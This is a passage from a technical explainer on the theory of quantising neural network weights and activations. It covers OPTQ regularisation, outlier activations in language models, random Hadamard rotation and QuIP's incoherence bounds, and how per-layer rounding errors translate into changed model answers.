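The result assumes an infinite alphabet, but a related bound on the distance between any quantised weight and its original value indicates how much range a real alphabet would need. For 262,144 tokens, 4,096 weights, F = 2 and 99% confidence, the bound is about 8.4δ. To rule out clipping, the alphabet must extend that far beyond the largest weight at both ends, which takes up about 17 steps. An 8-bit alphabet spans 255 steps, far more than this. A 4-bit alphabet spans only 15, so this bound cannot rule out clipping at 4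 bits, whatever the weights are.

### Choosing λ

The two results favour a larger λ, while keeping calibration error low favours a smaller one. Zhang and colleagues had earlier argued heuristically for the 1% default, on the grounds that a small multiple of ‖X‖²/N keeps their bound on calibration error low and still limits the average movement per weight to a few steps. George and Saab instead look for the λ that minimises their bound for new inputs. The factor 1/(1 − t) becomes very large if λ is too close to the threshold, and the penalty term dominates if λ is too large.

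They show that the best value is at least 4.5R² log(N/ε) and derive an upper limit for it. After dropping logarithms and assuming that input lengths do not vary much, they recommend a value that scales like the upper limit:

λ = β‖X‖² / (m^{1/3} · min(m, N)^{2/3}).

The theory does not determine the constant β, so they set it to 1 based on experiments. The table compares this rule with the alternatives for 262,144 tokens, 4,096 weights and ε = 0.01. Its values apply when all inputs have length R and all features have the same mean square, which is true if every feature is ±1.

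| Choice of λ | Size of λ | Bound for new inputs from the calibration distribution (ordinary OPTQ) | Bound for any new inputs, averaged over rounding (stochastic OPTQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% default | 0.64R² | None | 25δ² E‖z‖² |
| George and Saab's rule, β = 1 | 16R² | None | 1.25δ² E‖z‖² |
| 8R² log(N/ε) | 103R² | 1.3δ²R² | 0.40δ² E‖z‖² |

The recommended λ is 25 times the default but still below the theorem's threshold of 25.8R², because George and Saab drop a logarithm to simplify the rule. With β = 1, the rule satisfies the theorem only above about 538,000 tokens, roughly twice the size of the usual calibration set. Setting β to 2 would be enough for 262,144 tokens if the inputs all had the same length. The rule still greatly improves the bound for unfamiliar inputs, which has no minimum λ.

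### Three synthetic experiments

George and Saab test their rule on three artificial distributions with 64 features. For each, they draw m calibration inputs, work out how OPTQ would spread each rounding error over the remaining weights, and estimate the resulting squared error on 1,000 new inputs from the same distribution. They treat all rounding errors as equal in size, so the outcome depends on the calibration data and λ but not on any particular weights. They vary m and repeat each setting 30 times.

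The first distribution picks a row at random from a 64 × 64 Hadamard matrix, whose entries are all ±1 and whose rows are perpendicular. As in the example of the perpendicular axes, a small sample misses many directions, and seeing all 64 rows takes about 300 draws on average. Over the full distribution, no feature helps to predict another, so plain rounding is the best possible method and any adjustment OPTQ makes fits chance patterns in the sample.

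The second distribution draws from the same rows, but with probability proportional to 1/i for row i. The first row comes up about 21% of the time and the last about 0.3%. Small samples again contain chance patterns, but the inputs also concentrate on a few directions, which OPTQ can exploit.

The third imitates the output of a network layer. It multiplies 16 independent Gaussian numbers by a fixed random 64 × 16 matrix and replaces negative results with zero (ReLU). The 64 features therefore depend on only 16 numbers. These inputs have no maximum length, so the comparison theorem does not cover this experiment.

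George and Saab compare the new rule, at five values of β, with the 1% default and the rule from *Qronos*. Both existing rules worked well when the data had exploitable structure and the sample was large, but could produce large errors when the sample was small. With β = 1, the new rule greatly reduced the small-sample errors on both Hadamard distributions. It also kept errors low for large samples on the second and third distributions.

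The experiments support the explanation that a small λ lets OPTQ fit chance features of the sample. They are weaker evidence for β = 1 as a general setting, because George and Saab chose that value on the same three distributions. The comparison with *Qronos* also needs care, because the two papers define its λ differently. George and Saab give it as 0.001 times the largest singular value of X. *Qronos* uses the largest singular value of XᵀX, which is the square of X's largest singular value, multiplied by 0.001 for joint weight and activation quantisation and by 0.000001 for weights alone.

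George and Saab did not test a language model. With 4,096 features, the usual language-model calibration set of 262,144 tokens has 64 tokens per feature, which is not small by their measure, although dependence between tokens lowers the effective number. The large errors in the experiments occurred in small samples, so it is unclear how much a larger λ would help in practice. A larger λ could also make OPTQ worse by suppressing useful adjustments. Measuring the layer error of a real model on fresh text for several values of λ would show which effect is larger, though only for one layer at a time.

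## Outlier activations in language models, and random rotation as a remedy

The GPFQ theorem assumes independent Gaussian features, and the OPTQ theorem assumes vectors of limited length. But activations in language models often include a few values thousands of times larger than the rest. Engineers now commonly handle these by rotating the activations and weights before rounding, which spreads each large value over all the features. The guarantee for rotation holds for any fixed weights and data, because its probability is over random signs that the engineer draws.

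### How large activations get

According to *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026), Timkey and Van Schijndel first identified features with extremely large activations in GPT-2 in 2021. Researchers now distinguish outlier channels, which are features that are large on many tokens, from massive activations, which are huge values in a few features of a single token, often the first in the text. Massive activations barely change from one text to another. Sun and colleagues introduced a test in 2024 that counts a value as massive if it exceeds 100 and is also more than 1,000 times the median absolute value in the same token's vector.

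In *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) ran 24 openly available models on 5,000 texts, and 20 of the models had massive activations by this test. The largest value was 13,248 in Qwen2.5-7B, 35,328 in Qwen3-32B and 696,320 in Gemma3-27B-it, but only 132 in Qwen3.5-35B-A3B. In the layer of Qwen2.5-7B that reached 13,248, about 99% of values were below 4. When Chen and colleagues repeated the scan of four models on random subsets of 1,000 texts, the maxima varied by about 10% at most.

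The maximum usually grows with model size within a family, but size alone doesn't predict it. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, peaked at 1,512, less than a twentieth of the value for Qwen3-32B. Chen and colleagues compared only two such pairs, so differences in training could also explain the gap.

Training affects outliers. *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) describes a 1.4-billion-parameter model that Park and colleagues trained without the usual outliers by replacing the standard optimiser, Adam. Changing the architecture may not be enough to prevent them. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), small models with a separate, protected channel for their answers developed the same first-token outlier inside that channel. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (2026), Mao, Chen and colleagues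 traced the outliers in six models to a single input channel of one feed-forward layer. When that channel's value is extreme enough, the layer's output contains massive activations.

Outliers also make activations look low-dimensional. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found that one or two principal components explain 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of models with large activations there, such as Qwen2.5-1.5B. In models without these large activations, such as Llama-3-8B, it takes hundreds of components. The low number may therefore reflect the outliers more than any low-dimensional structure in the remaining values. Lybrand and Saab's subspace theorem requires inputs that lie exactly in a subspace, and neither finding shows that activations do.

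### One large input

Suppose one of the example neuron's 4,096 inputs is 1,000 instead of 1, while the others stay at ±1. Each weight's rounding error now contributes a term that lies in an interval of width δ|x_i|, so δ²‖x‖² replaces nδ² in Hoeffding's inequality, and the 99% bound becomes about 1.63δ‖x‖. The outlier increases ‖x‖ from 64 to about 1,002, which raises the bound from 104δ to about 1,631δ.

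The worst case rises much less, from 2,048δ to about 2,548δ. The bound is now 64% of the worst case instead of 5%, because one term dominates the sum and no other term is large enough to cancel it. Treating the large input separately gives a tighter bound of 604δ, since its term is at most 500δ and the others add up to at most 104δ with 99% confidence. Even so, the typical error is about 289δ, compared with 18.5δ before.

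If the outlier has nearly the same value every time it occurs, it also adds nearly the same error every time. Therefore, an argument that treats the inputs as random with mean zero does not cover this case.

Outliers can also raise R, the maximum length of an input vector in George and Saab's theorem. If one token's vector in each 2,048-token passage has length 1,002 and the others have length 64, R² is about 219 times the mean squared length. OPTQ's default λ would then need about 2.3 billion calibration tokens to satisfy the theorem, instead of 10.6 million.

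Real layers differ in how closely they match this example. Chen and colleagues found almost all the maxima in the hidden state, the vector for each token to which every block of the network adds its output. Models of the Llama and Qwen type rescale this vector to a standard size before the attention layers and the first linear layers of each feed-forward block, which largely evens out the lengths there. They do not rescale the input to the down-projection, the block's last linear layer. Chen and colleagues recorded single values but not the lengths of whole vectors, so their survey doesn't give the ratio of R to a typical length.

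### How rotation spreads an outlier

An orthogonal matrix V rotates a vector without changing its length. If we rotate both the input and the weights, the neuron's output stays the same, because Vx·Vw = x·w. We then round the rotated weights, and the rotated activations if we want to quantise those too.

A common choice for V is a Hadamard matrix, scaled so that all its entries are ±1/√N. Each rotated value is then a signed sum of all the original values, divided by √N. With N = 4,096, an original value of 1,000 adds only about ±15.6 to each rotated value.

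A fixed Hadamard matrix can create outliers for some inputs. For example, the standard one turns a vector of 4,096 ones into a single value of 64 and 4,095 zeros. Flipping the sign of each feature at random before rotating makes such outliers unlikely. *Turning LLM Activations Quantization-Friendly* (2025) omits this step, so the guarantee below does not cover its rotation.

With random signs, Hoeffding's inequality applies to every rotated value. If x is fixed before we draw the signs, then with probability at least 1 − ε no rotated value exceeds

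√(2 log(2N/ε)) · ‖x‖/√N.

Here ‖x‖/√N is the root-mean-square value of the input. For N = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, the largest value is at most 5.2 times the root mean square. A bound that covers 262,144 tokens at once is only slightly larger, at 7.2 times the root mean square. The ratio of the largest value to the root mean square, called the crest factor, is 64 before rotation in the example and about 1.2 after it.

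A lower crest factor helps most when we round activations. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a few huge values can dominate a shared quantisation step and leave little resolution for the others. If we round the example input to 8 bits and set the step to the largest value divided by 127, the step is 7.9. All 4,095 inputs of ±1 then round to zero, and the total squared error is 4,095. After rotation, the largest value is about 19, the step is 0.15 and the total squared error is about 8. At 4 bits, the step after rotation is still 2.7, and rotation reduces the error only to about 2,600.

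For round-to-nearest on the weights, rotation leaves the Hoeffding bound at 1,631δ, because the bound depends on the input only through its length, which rotation preserves. Rotation can improve the bound only by reducing the range of the weights, which allows a smaller step δ. If the largest weight falls from 20 times the root mean square to 4 times, the same number of bits can cover the range with a step one fifth as large, and the bound falls to about 326 of the original steps. Rotation also doesn't change R or the λ that George and Saab's theorem requires, but their error bound for OPTQ is proportional to δ², so a smaller step reduces it.

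Tests on an image super-resolution network in *Any Orthogonal Transform Will Do* (2026) also suggest that rotation helps by narrowing the range of values. The standardised effect of rotation on activations was 0.95 for range and 0.36 for closeness to a normal distribution. Rotating only the activations improved image quality by 0.36 decibels, while rotating only the weights reduced it by 0.22 decibels.

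### What QuIP proves

Rotation can also help OPTQ at a fixed δ, because it changes how well the later weights can offset earlier errors. Chee, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *QuIP*, analyse this effect through a property called incoherence. A weight matrix W with P neurons and N inputs is μ-incoherent if

max |W_ij| ≤ μ‖W‖ / √(PN),

which means that no weight is larger than μ times the root-mean-square weight.

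The matrix H = XᵀX/m, the average of xxᵀ over the calibration inputs, summarises the data. H is μ-incoherent if it has a full set of unit eigenvectors with no entry larger than μ/√N in magnitude. The smallest possible μ is 1. For N = 4,096 features, the largest is 64, which occurs when an eigenvector points along a single feature, as it can with an outlier channel.

Chee and colleagues rotate both sides of W by random orthogonal matrices, each built from two smaller ones to save computation. In a follow-up, Tseng, Chee and colleagues (2024), in *QuIP#*, use Hadamard matrices with random signs instead. They prove that each of these values holds with probability at least 1 − ε over the signs:

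μ_H = √(2 log(2N²/ε)) and μ_W = 2 log(4PN/ε).

For N = P = 4,096 and ε = 0.01, the two bounds are 6.6 and 45. The second is loose, since the largest entry of a Gaussian matrix of this size is typically about 5.5 times the root mean square. An engineer can avoid this by measuring μ after the rotation, using the formulas in *KronQ* (2026).

To see what incoherence adds, suppose the weights are spread uniformly between allowed values and the alphabet is infinite. Round-to-nearest then has a mean squared calibration error of (δ²/12)·tr(H) per neuron, where tr(H) is the mean squared input length. OPTQ without regularisation has (δ²/12)·tr(D). For each feature, D contains the mean square of the part that the features still to be rounded cannot predict. Chee and colleagues show that no other method of the same type, with linear corrections that depend only on H, has a lower average. They then prove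 that

tr(D) ≤ (μ²/N) · (tr √H)²,

where tr √H is the sum of the square roots of H's eigenvalues.

If a neuron's first input is always 1,000 and its other inputs are independently ±1, no feature helps to predict another before rotation. So tr(D) = tr(H), and OPTQ does no better than round-to-nearest, with a root-mean-square error of 289δ. After rotation, the inequality with μ = 6.6 limits the error to 152δ. The error calculated from the exact tr(D) is about 19δ, almost as low as without the outlier.

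The error falls because rotation turns the outlier into a pattern shared by all 4,096 features. OPTQ can then use later weights to offset the errors that earlier weights cause along this pattern. This works only while the outlier stays in the same channel. If it moved to a different channel in new inputs, the error would typically return to about 290δ.

Chee and colleagues also show that a bound based only on the eigenvalues of H needs some condition like incoherence. This is because a diagonal H, as in the unrotated example, can have any set of eigenvalues but gives OPTQ no advantage over round-to-nearest.

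The guarantee is weaker for real data than in this example. If we know only that H has rank k, the inequality guarantees an improvement over round-to-nearest only when μ²k is below N, which for μ = 6.6 and N = 4,096 means a rank of 93 or less. Chee and colleagues found that in most layers of the OPT language models with up to 2.7 billion parameters, fewer than a quarter of H's eigenvalues exceeded 1% of the largest, so H is low-rank only in a loose sense. Direct measurements of the error term give stronger evidence of an improvement. In these models tr(D) was at most 65% of tr(H), so OPTQ's average squared calibration error should be at least 35% lower than round-to-nearest's at the same step.

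These theorems bound only the calibration error, not the error on new inputs.

The assumption of an infinite alphabet also matters. Chee and colleagues construct an example in which clipping to a 4-bit alphabet makes OPTQ worse than round-to-nearest. They prove that a modified algorithm with stochastic rounding keeps every weight within the range with high probability. They do not use this version in practice, because it needs much more computation and clipping rarely caused problems in their experiments.

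QuIP's preprocessing had its largest effects at low precision. On OPT-30B, round-to-nearest at 3 bits raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, from 9.56 to 1,565. With QuIP's preprocessing, the same rounding gave 9.89. For OPTQ at 4 bits, preprocessing made almost no difference (9.59 without it and 9.60 with it). Besides rotating the weights, the preprocessing rescales them and chooses a narrower range, so the improvement is not due to rotation alone. On OPT-350M at 3 bits, rotation alone gave a perplexity of 42.3, rescaling alone gave 32.6, and all the steps together gave 26.4.

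### How close rotated values are to Gaussian

*QTIP* (2024) describes weights after a random Hadamard rotation as approximately independent Gaussians. Incoherence alone does not imply this. After rotation, the example input with one value of 1,000 has values clustered around +15.6 and −15.6, so it is highly incoherent but far from Gaussian. Tseng and colleagues cite the central limit theorem for the weights, but that theorem requires many contributions of comparable size.

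Most measurements of trained weights fit a Gaussian shape after rotation. A standard measure is excess kurtosis, which is 0 for a Gaussian distribution, positive for heavier tails and −1.2 for a uniform distribution. *Qift* (2026) reports that rotation reduced mean excess kurtosis from 5.16 to 0.004 in LLaMA-2-7B and from 2.06 to 0.04 in LLaMA-3.1-8B. In Qwen models, *Multi-Bitwidth Quantization for LLMs Using Additive Codebooks* (2026) found values between 0.7 and 6.1 before rotation and lower values after it.

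The effect of rotation can differ for small groups of weights that share a step. *Rotate, Clip, and Partition* (2025) found that rotation made a flat distribution more peaked in groups of 128 weights from LLaMA-2 7B, which may hurt 2-bit quantisation. A Gaussian distribution is also not ideal for an evenly spaced alphabet, so *KurTail* (2025) learns a rotation that brings the distribution closer to uniform.

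*Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization* (von Berg, Datres and colleagues, 2026) calculates the best quantisation step for Gaussian weights and tests it with OPTQ at 3 bits on Llama-3.1-8B. Without rotation, this step gave a perplexity of about 930,000, compared with 11.8 for the best of five other rules for choosing the step. After a Hadamard rotation, the Gaussian step gave 9.2 and the best other rule 9.1. At 2 bits, the Gaussian step remained clearly worse even after rotation.

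The theorem of von Berg and colleagues is less informative at N = 4,096. It shows that the normalised error of round-to-nearest approaches a simple limit as N grows, provided the weights are independent and Gaussian and the inputs are spread over enough directions. But at this N and 4 bits, the theorem allows the error to deviate from the limit by about 10, while the limit itself is always below 1. They do not show that either assumption holds for trained networks.

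*Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove* (Sathyanarayanan and Xu, 2026) measures the activations entering every linear layer in five language models. The table gives mean crest factors for the attention inputs (query, key and value layers) and the down-projection inputs. Gaussian vectors of the same widths have crest factors between 3.6 and 4.0.

| Model | Attention inputs, original | Attention inputs, rotated | Down-projection inputs, original | Down-projection inputs, rotated |
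|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 12.0 | 3.71 | 27.2 | 3.88 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 19.7 | 3.46 | 28.3 | 3.73 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.7 | 3.50 | 33.1 | 6.98 |
| Qwen3-8B | 25.8 | 3.61 | 38.6 | 3.87 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 17.3 | 3.52 | 47.2 | 3.65 |

The exception, Qwen3-4B, has 9,728 down-projection inputs, and the software that Sathyanarayanan and Xu used has no Hadamard matrix of that size. They first rotated the inputs in 19 blocks of 512, which confines each outlier to its own block. They then used a full-size Hadamard matrix from outside the software, which lowered the crest factor to 3.85. Of 42 popular open models they checked, 10 have at least one width for which the software has no Hadamard matrix.

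These statistics leave out the massive activation on the first token. They also describe single values within a token and, as Sathyanarayanan and Xu point out, do not show that the values are jointly Gaussian.

The GPFQ theorem for Gaussian data requires uncorrelated features with equal variance. Rotation cannot produce such features unless the original features already meet this requirement, because it leaves the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix unchanged, and the requirement holds only when those eigenvalues are all equal. Rotation comes closer to satisfying the subspace version of the theorem, because a uniformly random rotation spreads any fixed subspace over all the features. The theorem also assumes that the weights are independent of the data, but the same rotation acts on both.

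Rotation makes activation rounding errors behave more like independent noise. When a value rounds to zero, the error is exactly minus that value, so it depends completely on the input. Without rotation, 93–98% of down-projection inputs round to zero at 4 bits, and these values account for 19–31% of the squared length. After a full rotation, 19–22% round to zero, and they account for only 0.5% of the squared length.

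Sathyanarayanan and Xu then replaced the 4-bit rounding error with Gaussian noise of the same size. In the rotated models, the noise did 81–121% as much damage as the real error on a copying task. On a retrieval task, it did 59% as much in Llama-3.2-3B and 63% as much in Gemma-2-2B, so even after rotation the real error has some structure that matters for retrieval.

Several theorems rely on stochastic rounding, but it performed worse than round-to-nearest in all four models that Sathyanarayanan and Xu tested. In Llama-3.2-3B, perplexity was 7.46 before quantisation, 8.42 with round-to-nearest and 10.11 with stochastic rounding. They attribute the worse performance to stochastic rounding's larger mean squared error.

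### The assumptions and the evidence

| Assumption | Evidence from trained networks | What rotation changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian data with independent features | Sathyanarayanan and Xu found mean crest factors of 7.5–47.2 in five models, far above the Gaussian range. | Single values look close to Gaussian, apart from the excluded first token. Correlated features do not become independent. |
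| Bounded norm | Chen and colleagues found largest single values from 122 to 696,320. No measurement found of the largest vector length relative to the average. | R stays the same. |
| Independent samples | No measurement found of how strongly tokens in a text depend on one another. Attention makes each token's activations depend on other tokens. | Nothing. |
| Low dimension | One or two components explain 50–90% of the variance in some models' middle layers, while other models need hundreds. No measurement found of inputs lying exactly in a subspace. | The dimension stays the same, but the directions spread over all features. |
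| Random weights | Trained weights are fixed, and their tails are usually heavier than Gaussian, with excess kurtosis of 0.7–6.1 in Qwen models. | The overall distribution is usually close to Gaussian. The random signs supply real randomness, but do not make the weights independent. |
| No clipping | On Llama-3.1-8B at 3 bits, von Berg and colleagues obtained a perplexity of 41.5 with a range covering every original weight and 11.8 with the best rule. | Covering every weight still costs accuracy: perplexity was 15.4, compared with 9.1 for the best rule. |

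## From a bound on error to a bound on changed answers

The theorems so far cover a single layer, but a benchmark scores the answers of the whole network. *On the Relationship between Model Quantization and Model Inversion Attacks* (Liu and Zhu, 2026) traces the layer errors to the final output, then compares the output error with the answer margin.

### Replacing one layer at a time

Quantising the network one layer at a time, starting from layer 1, gives a series of networks that runs from the original to the fully quantised one. The output error is the sum of the differences in output between neighbouring networks in this series.

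Two neighbours differ in a single layer, k. The layers before it are quantised in both, so layer k receives the same input, and its output changes by its layer error e_k on that input. The layers after it still have their original weights in both. Suppose these later layers have a Lipschitz constant of L_k, which means that they never move two outputs more than L_k times as far apart as the two inputs. The final outputs then differ by at most L_k‖e_k‖. For a network with K layers, adding up the differences gives

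‖output error‖ ≤ L_1‖e_1‖ + L_2‖e_2‖ + … + L_K‖e_K‖.

Liu and Zhu treat the rounding of activations as extra steps in the series, so the inequality also covers networks that quantise both weights and activations.

The inequality uses each layer's error on the inputs that the quantised earlier layers produce, so a bound that holds only for the original network's activations is not enough. The failure probabilities can also add up, so if each of 32 layer bounds may fail with probability ε, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 32ε.

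The usual way to bound L_k is to multiply the Lipschitz constants of the later layers. In a language model, each block adds its output to the hidden state. If the block alone has a constant of 0.2, the sum has a constant of at most 1.2. An error that passes through 32 such blocks can grow by a factor of up to 1.2³², or about 342. If each of the 32 blocks also introduces an error of size e, the bound on the output error is about 1,704e. With a factor of 1 per block, the bound would be 32e, and with 0.9 it would be less than 10e.

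Attention layers complicate this calculation because they multiply activations by one another. Their sensitivity therefore grows with the size of the activations, and a finite constant can bound it only over a limited range of activations. Massive activations make that range large.

The single-layer bounds are too weak to be useful when added across layers. For the neuron with 4,096 weights, George and Saab's theorem limits the root-mean-square error under OPTQ to 73δ, or 38% of the neuron's typical output of 192δ. If every layer had a relative error of 38% and later layers passed it on without amplifying it, the errors of 32 layers could total 12 times the size of the output.

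Some algorithms reduce the total error by offsetting errors from earlier layers. Zhang and colleagues compare how OPTQ and a related algorithm, Qronos, handle these inherited errors, but only on the calibration data. OPTQ usually chooses weights to approximate the outputs that the original weights would give on the partly quantised network's activations, so the inherited error remains in full. Qronos, like GPFQ, chooses weights to approximate the original network's outputs, which removes much of the inherited error that a change of weights can offset.

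### Bounds for whole networks and measured errors

Houache, Aujol and Traonmilin (2026), in *On the Impact of the Parametrization of Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, derive bounds of this kind for image networks. They improve on a 2023 bound by Gonon and colleagues, which raises the most sensitive layer's constant to a power close to the number of layers. The new bound uses each layer's own constant. It also depends on the number of weights in a convolutional filter, whereas the older bound depends on the number of values in the layer's input.

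In the paper's 2025 preprint, Houache and colleagues evaluate both bounds for the convolutional parts of three trained networks. The constants in the table are the growth factors for each layer.

| Network | Layers | Constant in the 2023 bound | Constant in the new bound | Improvement in the bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 18 | 84 | 44 | 10⁸ times |
| ResNet50 | 50 | 108 | 37 | 10²⁷ times |
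| MobileNetV2 | 53 | 101 | 9 | 10⁵⁶ times |

Even so, the new bound is about 10³² for ResNet18 and 10⁵³ for MobileNetV2, while Houache and colleagues observed output errors of at most about 10³. The bound is proportional to the largest change in any weight, so each extra bit roughly halves it. Reducing the ResNet18 bound to 10³ would take about 96 more bits per weight.

The bound is so large because it assumes the worst case at every layer. A layer amplifies an error by its full constant only if the error's signs match those of one neuron's weights, and in a real network this rarely happens in layer after layer.

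In the same experiments, Houache and colleagues compared round-to-nearest with rounding every weight down. Rounding down doubles the largest possible weight error, so under the bound it should need one more bit to reach the same output error. In practice it needed about four more bits to match the original accuracy. A likely reason is that errors from rounding down all have the same sign, so they add up instead of cancelling.

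Worst-case bounds can be far too large even in a shallow network. In *Weight-Rounding Error in Deep Neural Networks*, Šíma and Vidnerová rounded the weights of a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits to 16 bits and calculated the range of possible errors for each neuron. The widest range was about ±0.016 in the first layer, ±2.7 in the second and ±85 in the third, but on the test data the errors of all the outputs added up to less than 0.1. They also prove that finding the exact maximum error is NP-hard even for two layers, so calculating it is usually infeasible for large networks.

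One way around this is to measure how far each layer's error moves the output on a sample of inputs. But this requires running the networks on those inputs, and directly comparing the original and quantised networks' outputs would already show which answers change.

### When an answer cannot change

Suppose we do have a bound on the output error. If every score moves by less than half the answer margin, the answer stays the same. To see why, let the top score be a and the runner-up b, so that the margin is a − b. After quantisation, the top answer's score is still above

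a − (a − b)/2 = (a + b)/2.

Every other score started at b or lower, so it is now below b + (a − b)/2, which is also (a + b)/2. The top answer therefore still has the highest score.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because the answer depends only on the differences between scores. If quantisation raises every score by 10, no answer changes, however small the margin.

We can turn this into a probability over test inputs. Choose any threshold t. If the margin is greater than 2t and every score moves by less than t, the answer cannot change. An answer can therefore change only if one of these conditions fails, and so

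P(answer changes) ≤ P(margin ≤ 2t) + P(some score moves by t or more).

This holds whether or not the errors and margins are independent. With a larger t, fewer errors count as large, but more inputs count as having a small margin.

Liu and Zhu apply the argument to the probabilities that a classifier assigns to its answers. They use Markov's inequality to replace the last term with the average error divided by t, and then choose the best t. This step loosens the bound considerably. Suppose the margins are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the largest change in any probability averages 0.001. The best t is then about 0.022, which gives an upper bound of 8.9% on the share of answers that change. If the largest change were never more than 0.001, at most 0.2% of answers could change.

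Their bound on the average error is also larger than we need for counting changed answers, because it includes a factor of √M/2, where M is the number of possible answers. This factor converts the length of the output error into a total difference in probability, and it is about 179 for a large language model with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens. We can leave it out because no single probability can change by more than the length of the output error.

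The first term, P(margin ≤ 2t), depends on the evaluation distribution, and some uses of a model produce mostly small margins. *When Bits Break Recourse* (Yahyati, El Makkaoui and colleagues, 2026) examines models used to show people the smallest feasible change to their data that would reverse a decision. The changed data lie just across the model's decision boundary, where margins are small. On ADULT, a standard dataset for such tests, 12.1% of the recommended changes no longer reversed the decision after quantisation with a method designed to preserve accuracy. Training the quantised model to preserve these decisions reduced the figure to 6.1% at matched accuracy and bit count.

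### Average errors and rare large errors

The second term in the inequality depends on rare large errors. Most of the theorems in the earlier sections bound only the mean squared error, which is a weak constraint on such errors.

Suppose a language model has 128,000 scores, one for each token in its vocabulary, and each score has a root-mean-square error of 0.1. With t = 1, Chebyshev's inequality gives

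P(a given score moves by 1 or more) ≤ 0.1²/1² = 1%.

Adding this up over 128,000 scores gives 1,280, which is useless as a bound on a probability. The mean squared error alone cannot give a much better result. If each score were off by 1 on 1% of inputs and exact on the rest, its root-mean-square error would be 0.1, and an average of 1,280 scores per input would be off by 1.

The result is very different if the errors have sub-Gaussian tails, which means that large errors are about as rare as under a normal distribution. With a scale of σ = 0.1, the condition is

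P(a given score moves by t or more) ≤ 2 exp(−t²/(2σ²)).

At t = 1 this is about 4 × 10⁻²², and the total over all 128,000 scores is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. We can reduce t to 0.58 before the total reaches 1%, whereas the Chebyshev bound needs t = 358 to get down to 1%.

Even t = 0.58 leaves many tokens without a guarantee. In a language model, a margin of 1.17 means the top token is 3.2 times as likely as the runner-up. The argument therefore gives no guarantee for any token where the runner-up is at least 31% as likely as the top choice.

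Whether a quantised network has sub-Gaussian errors depends on what is random. Under stochastic rounding, the rounding is random, and a single layer's errors on a fixed input can have sub-Gaussian tails. If the errors in the final scores had the same tails, t would only have to rise from 0.58 to 0.72 for the bound to cover all 128,000 scores on 10,000 test inputs, chosen before rounding, with a total failure probability of 1%. Zhang and colleagues prove a bound on the largest error for stochastic OPTQ, but it is much weaker. It covers every output of one layer on the calibration data. For 262,144 tokens, 4,096 inputs of ±1 and 128,000 outputs, the bound is at least 6,900δ at 99% confidence, which is more than three times the worst case for round-to-nearest.

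With ordinary rounding, the network is fixed and only the test input is random. Outlier activations can then produce rare large errors. Zhang and colleagues construct data for which ordinary OPTQ puts all of a neuron's calibration error on a single input. We cannot confirm from a test sample that large errors are as rare as in the example. If none of 10,000 independently drawn inputs has a large error, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 0.03% of inputs do.

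### Changes accumulate over generated text

A model that writes text chooses a new token at every step, so a small chance of change per token adds up. If each token has an independent 0.1% chance of changing, the chance of at least one change in 1,000 tokens is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Real changes may not be independent. At the same average rate, they could all fall in 0.1% of the texts, or every text could have exactly one. To guarantee at most a 1% chance of any change in a text without assuming independence, the rate per token would have to be 0.001% or lower.

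After the first changed token, the two models continue from different texts, so a bound on the output error for the same input does not limit how far the texts diverge. The final answer may still be the same, for example if the changed token is a synonym, or it may differ if the token is a digit in a calculation.

This calculation assumes that the model always chooses the token with the highest score. If it samples tokens at random instead, we can compare the two models' probabilities directly, without using margins. Liu and Zhu measure the difference by total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in the tokens' probabilities. If this averages 0.00001 per token along texts that the original model writes, the probability of any outcome of a 1,000-token text, such as a correct final answer, differs between the models by at most 1 percentage point. With an average of 0.001,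 the limit is 100 points, which is no guarantee.

### A guarantee of correct answers for a mixture of experts

Zhang and colleagues describe direct guarantees on benchmark accuracy as an open problem. *Efficient Quantization of Mixture-of-Experts with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (Chowdhury, El Maghraoui and colleagues, 2026) proves such a guarantee for a simplified network and an artificial distribution of inputs. A mixture-of-experts model contains several subnetworks, called experts, and a small router that assigns tokens to them.

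The inputs are sequences of vectors, one for each token. Let 𝒫 be a set of at most d perpendicular vectors of length one in d dimensions, and let o₁ and o₂ be two of them. The distribution is as follows:

- Each sequence contains exactly one of the vectors o₁, −o₁, o₂ and −o₂. The correct label is +1 if the vector is o₁ or −o₁, and −1 if it is o₂ or −o₂.
- With probability α, this vector is one of the rarer pair, o₁ or o₂. With probability 1 − α, it is one of the commoner pair, −o₁ or −o₂. The constant α lies between 0 and 1/4.
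- All the other tokens are independent draws from 𝒫 without o₁ and o₂, and each possible vector has a probability of order 1/d at most.

The network has a single block of two-layer experts, and its answer is the sign of their summed outputs. Before fine-tuning, each expert's router must already favour one of the four label-carrying vectors that matches the expert's fixed output sign. The theorem covers quantisation of only the experts' first-layer weights, at two levels of precision. The higher level goes to the experts whose router vectors grew least in length during fine-tuning. This group must be large enough to include every expert that handles a rare vector, and the weights of different experts must have similar variance.

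If both levels have enough bits, then with high probability the quantised network classifies every sequence from this distribution correctly. That probability is presumably over the randomness of fine-tuning, since the guarantee covers all test inputs.

The proof depends on large margins. Fine-tuning makes each expert respond strongly to its own vector, and every sequence contains one such vector, so every sequence's margin is too large for the rounding errors to reverse. Experts for common vectors respond more strongly, so they tolerate coarser rounding and can use log₂((1 − α)/α) fewer bits, or about 3.2 fewer for α = 0.1.

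The theorem doesn't give a specific number of required bits, because its conditions contain unspecified constants. The higher level grows like log₂ d. If we set the constants and the remaining factors to 1, d = 4,096 would require about 12 bits.

Real language models do not meet these conditions. A space of 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 perpendicular vectors, too few to have one for each token in a vocabulary of 128,000. Because of attention, the vectors that reach an expert are also neither independent nor limited to a fixed set. Finally, the theorem describes a task on which the network makes no errors. The full-precision Mixtral 8x7B, a mixture-of-experts language model, averaged 72.7% on the eight benchmarks that Chowdhury and colleagues used.

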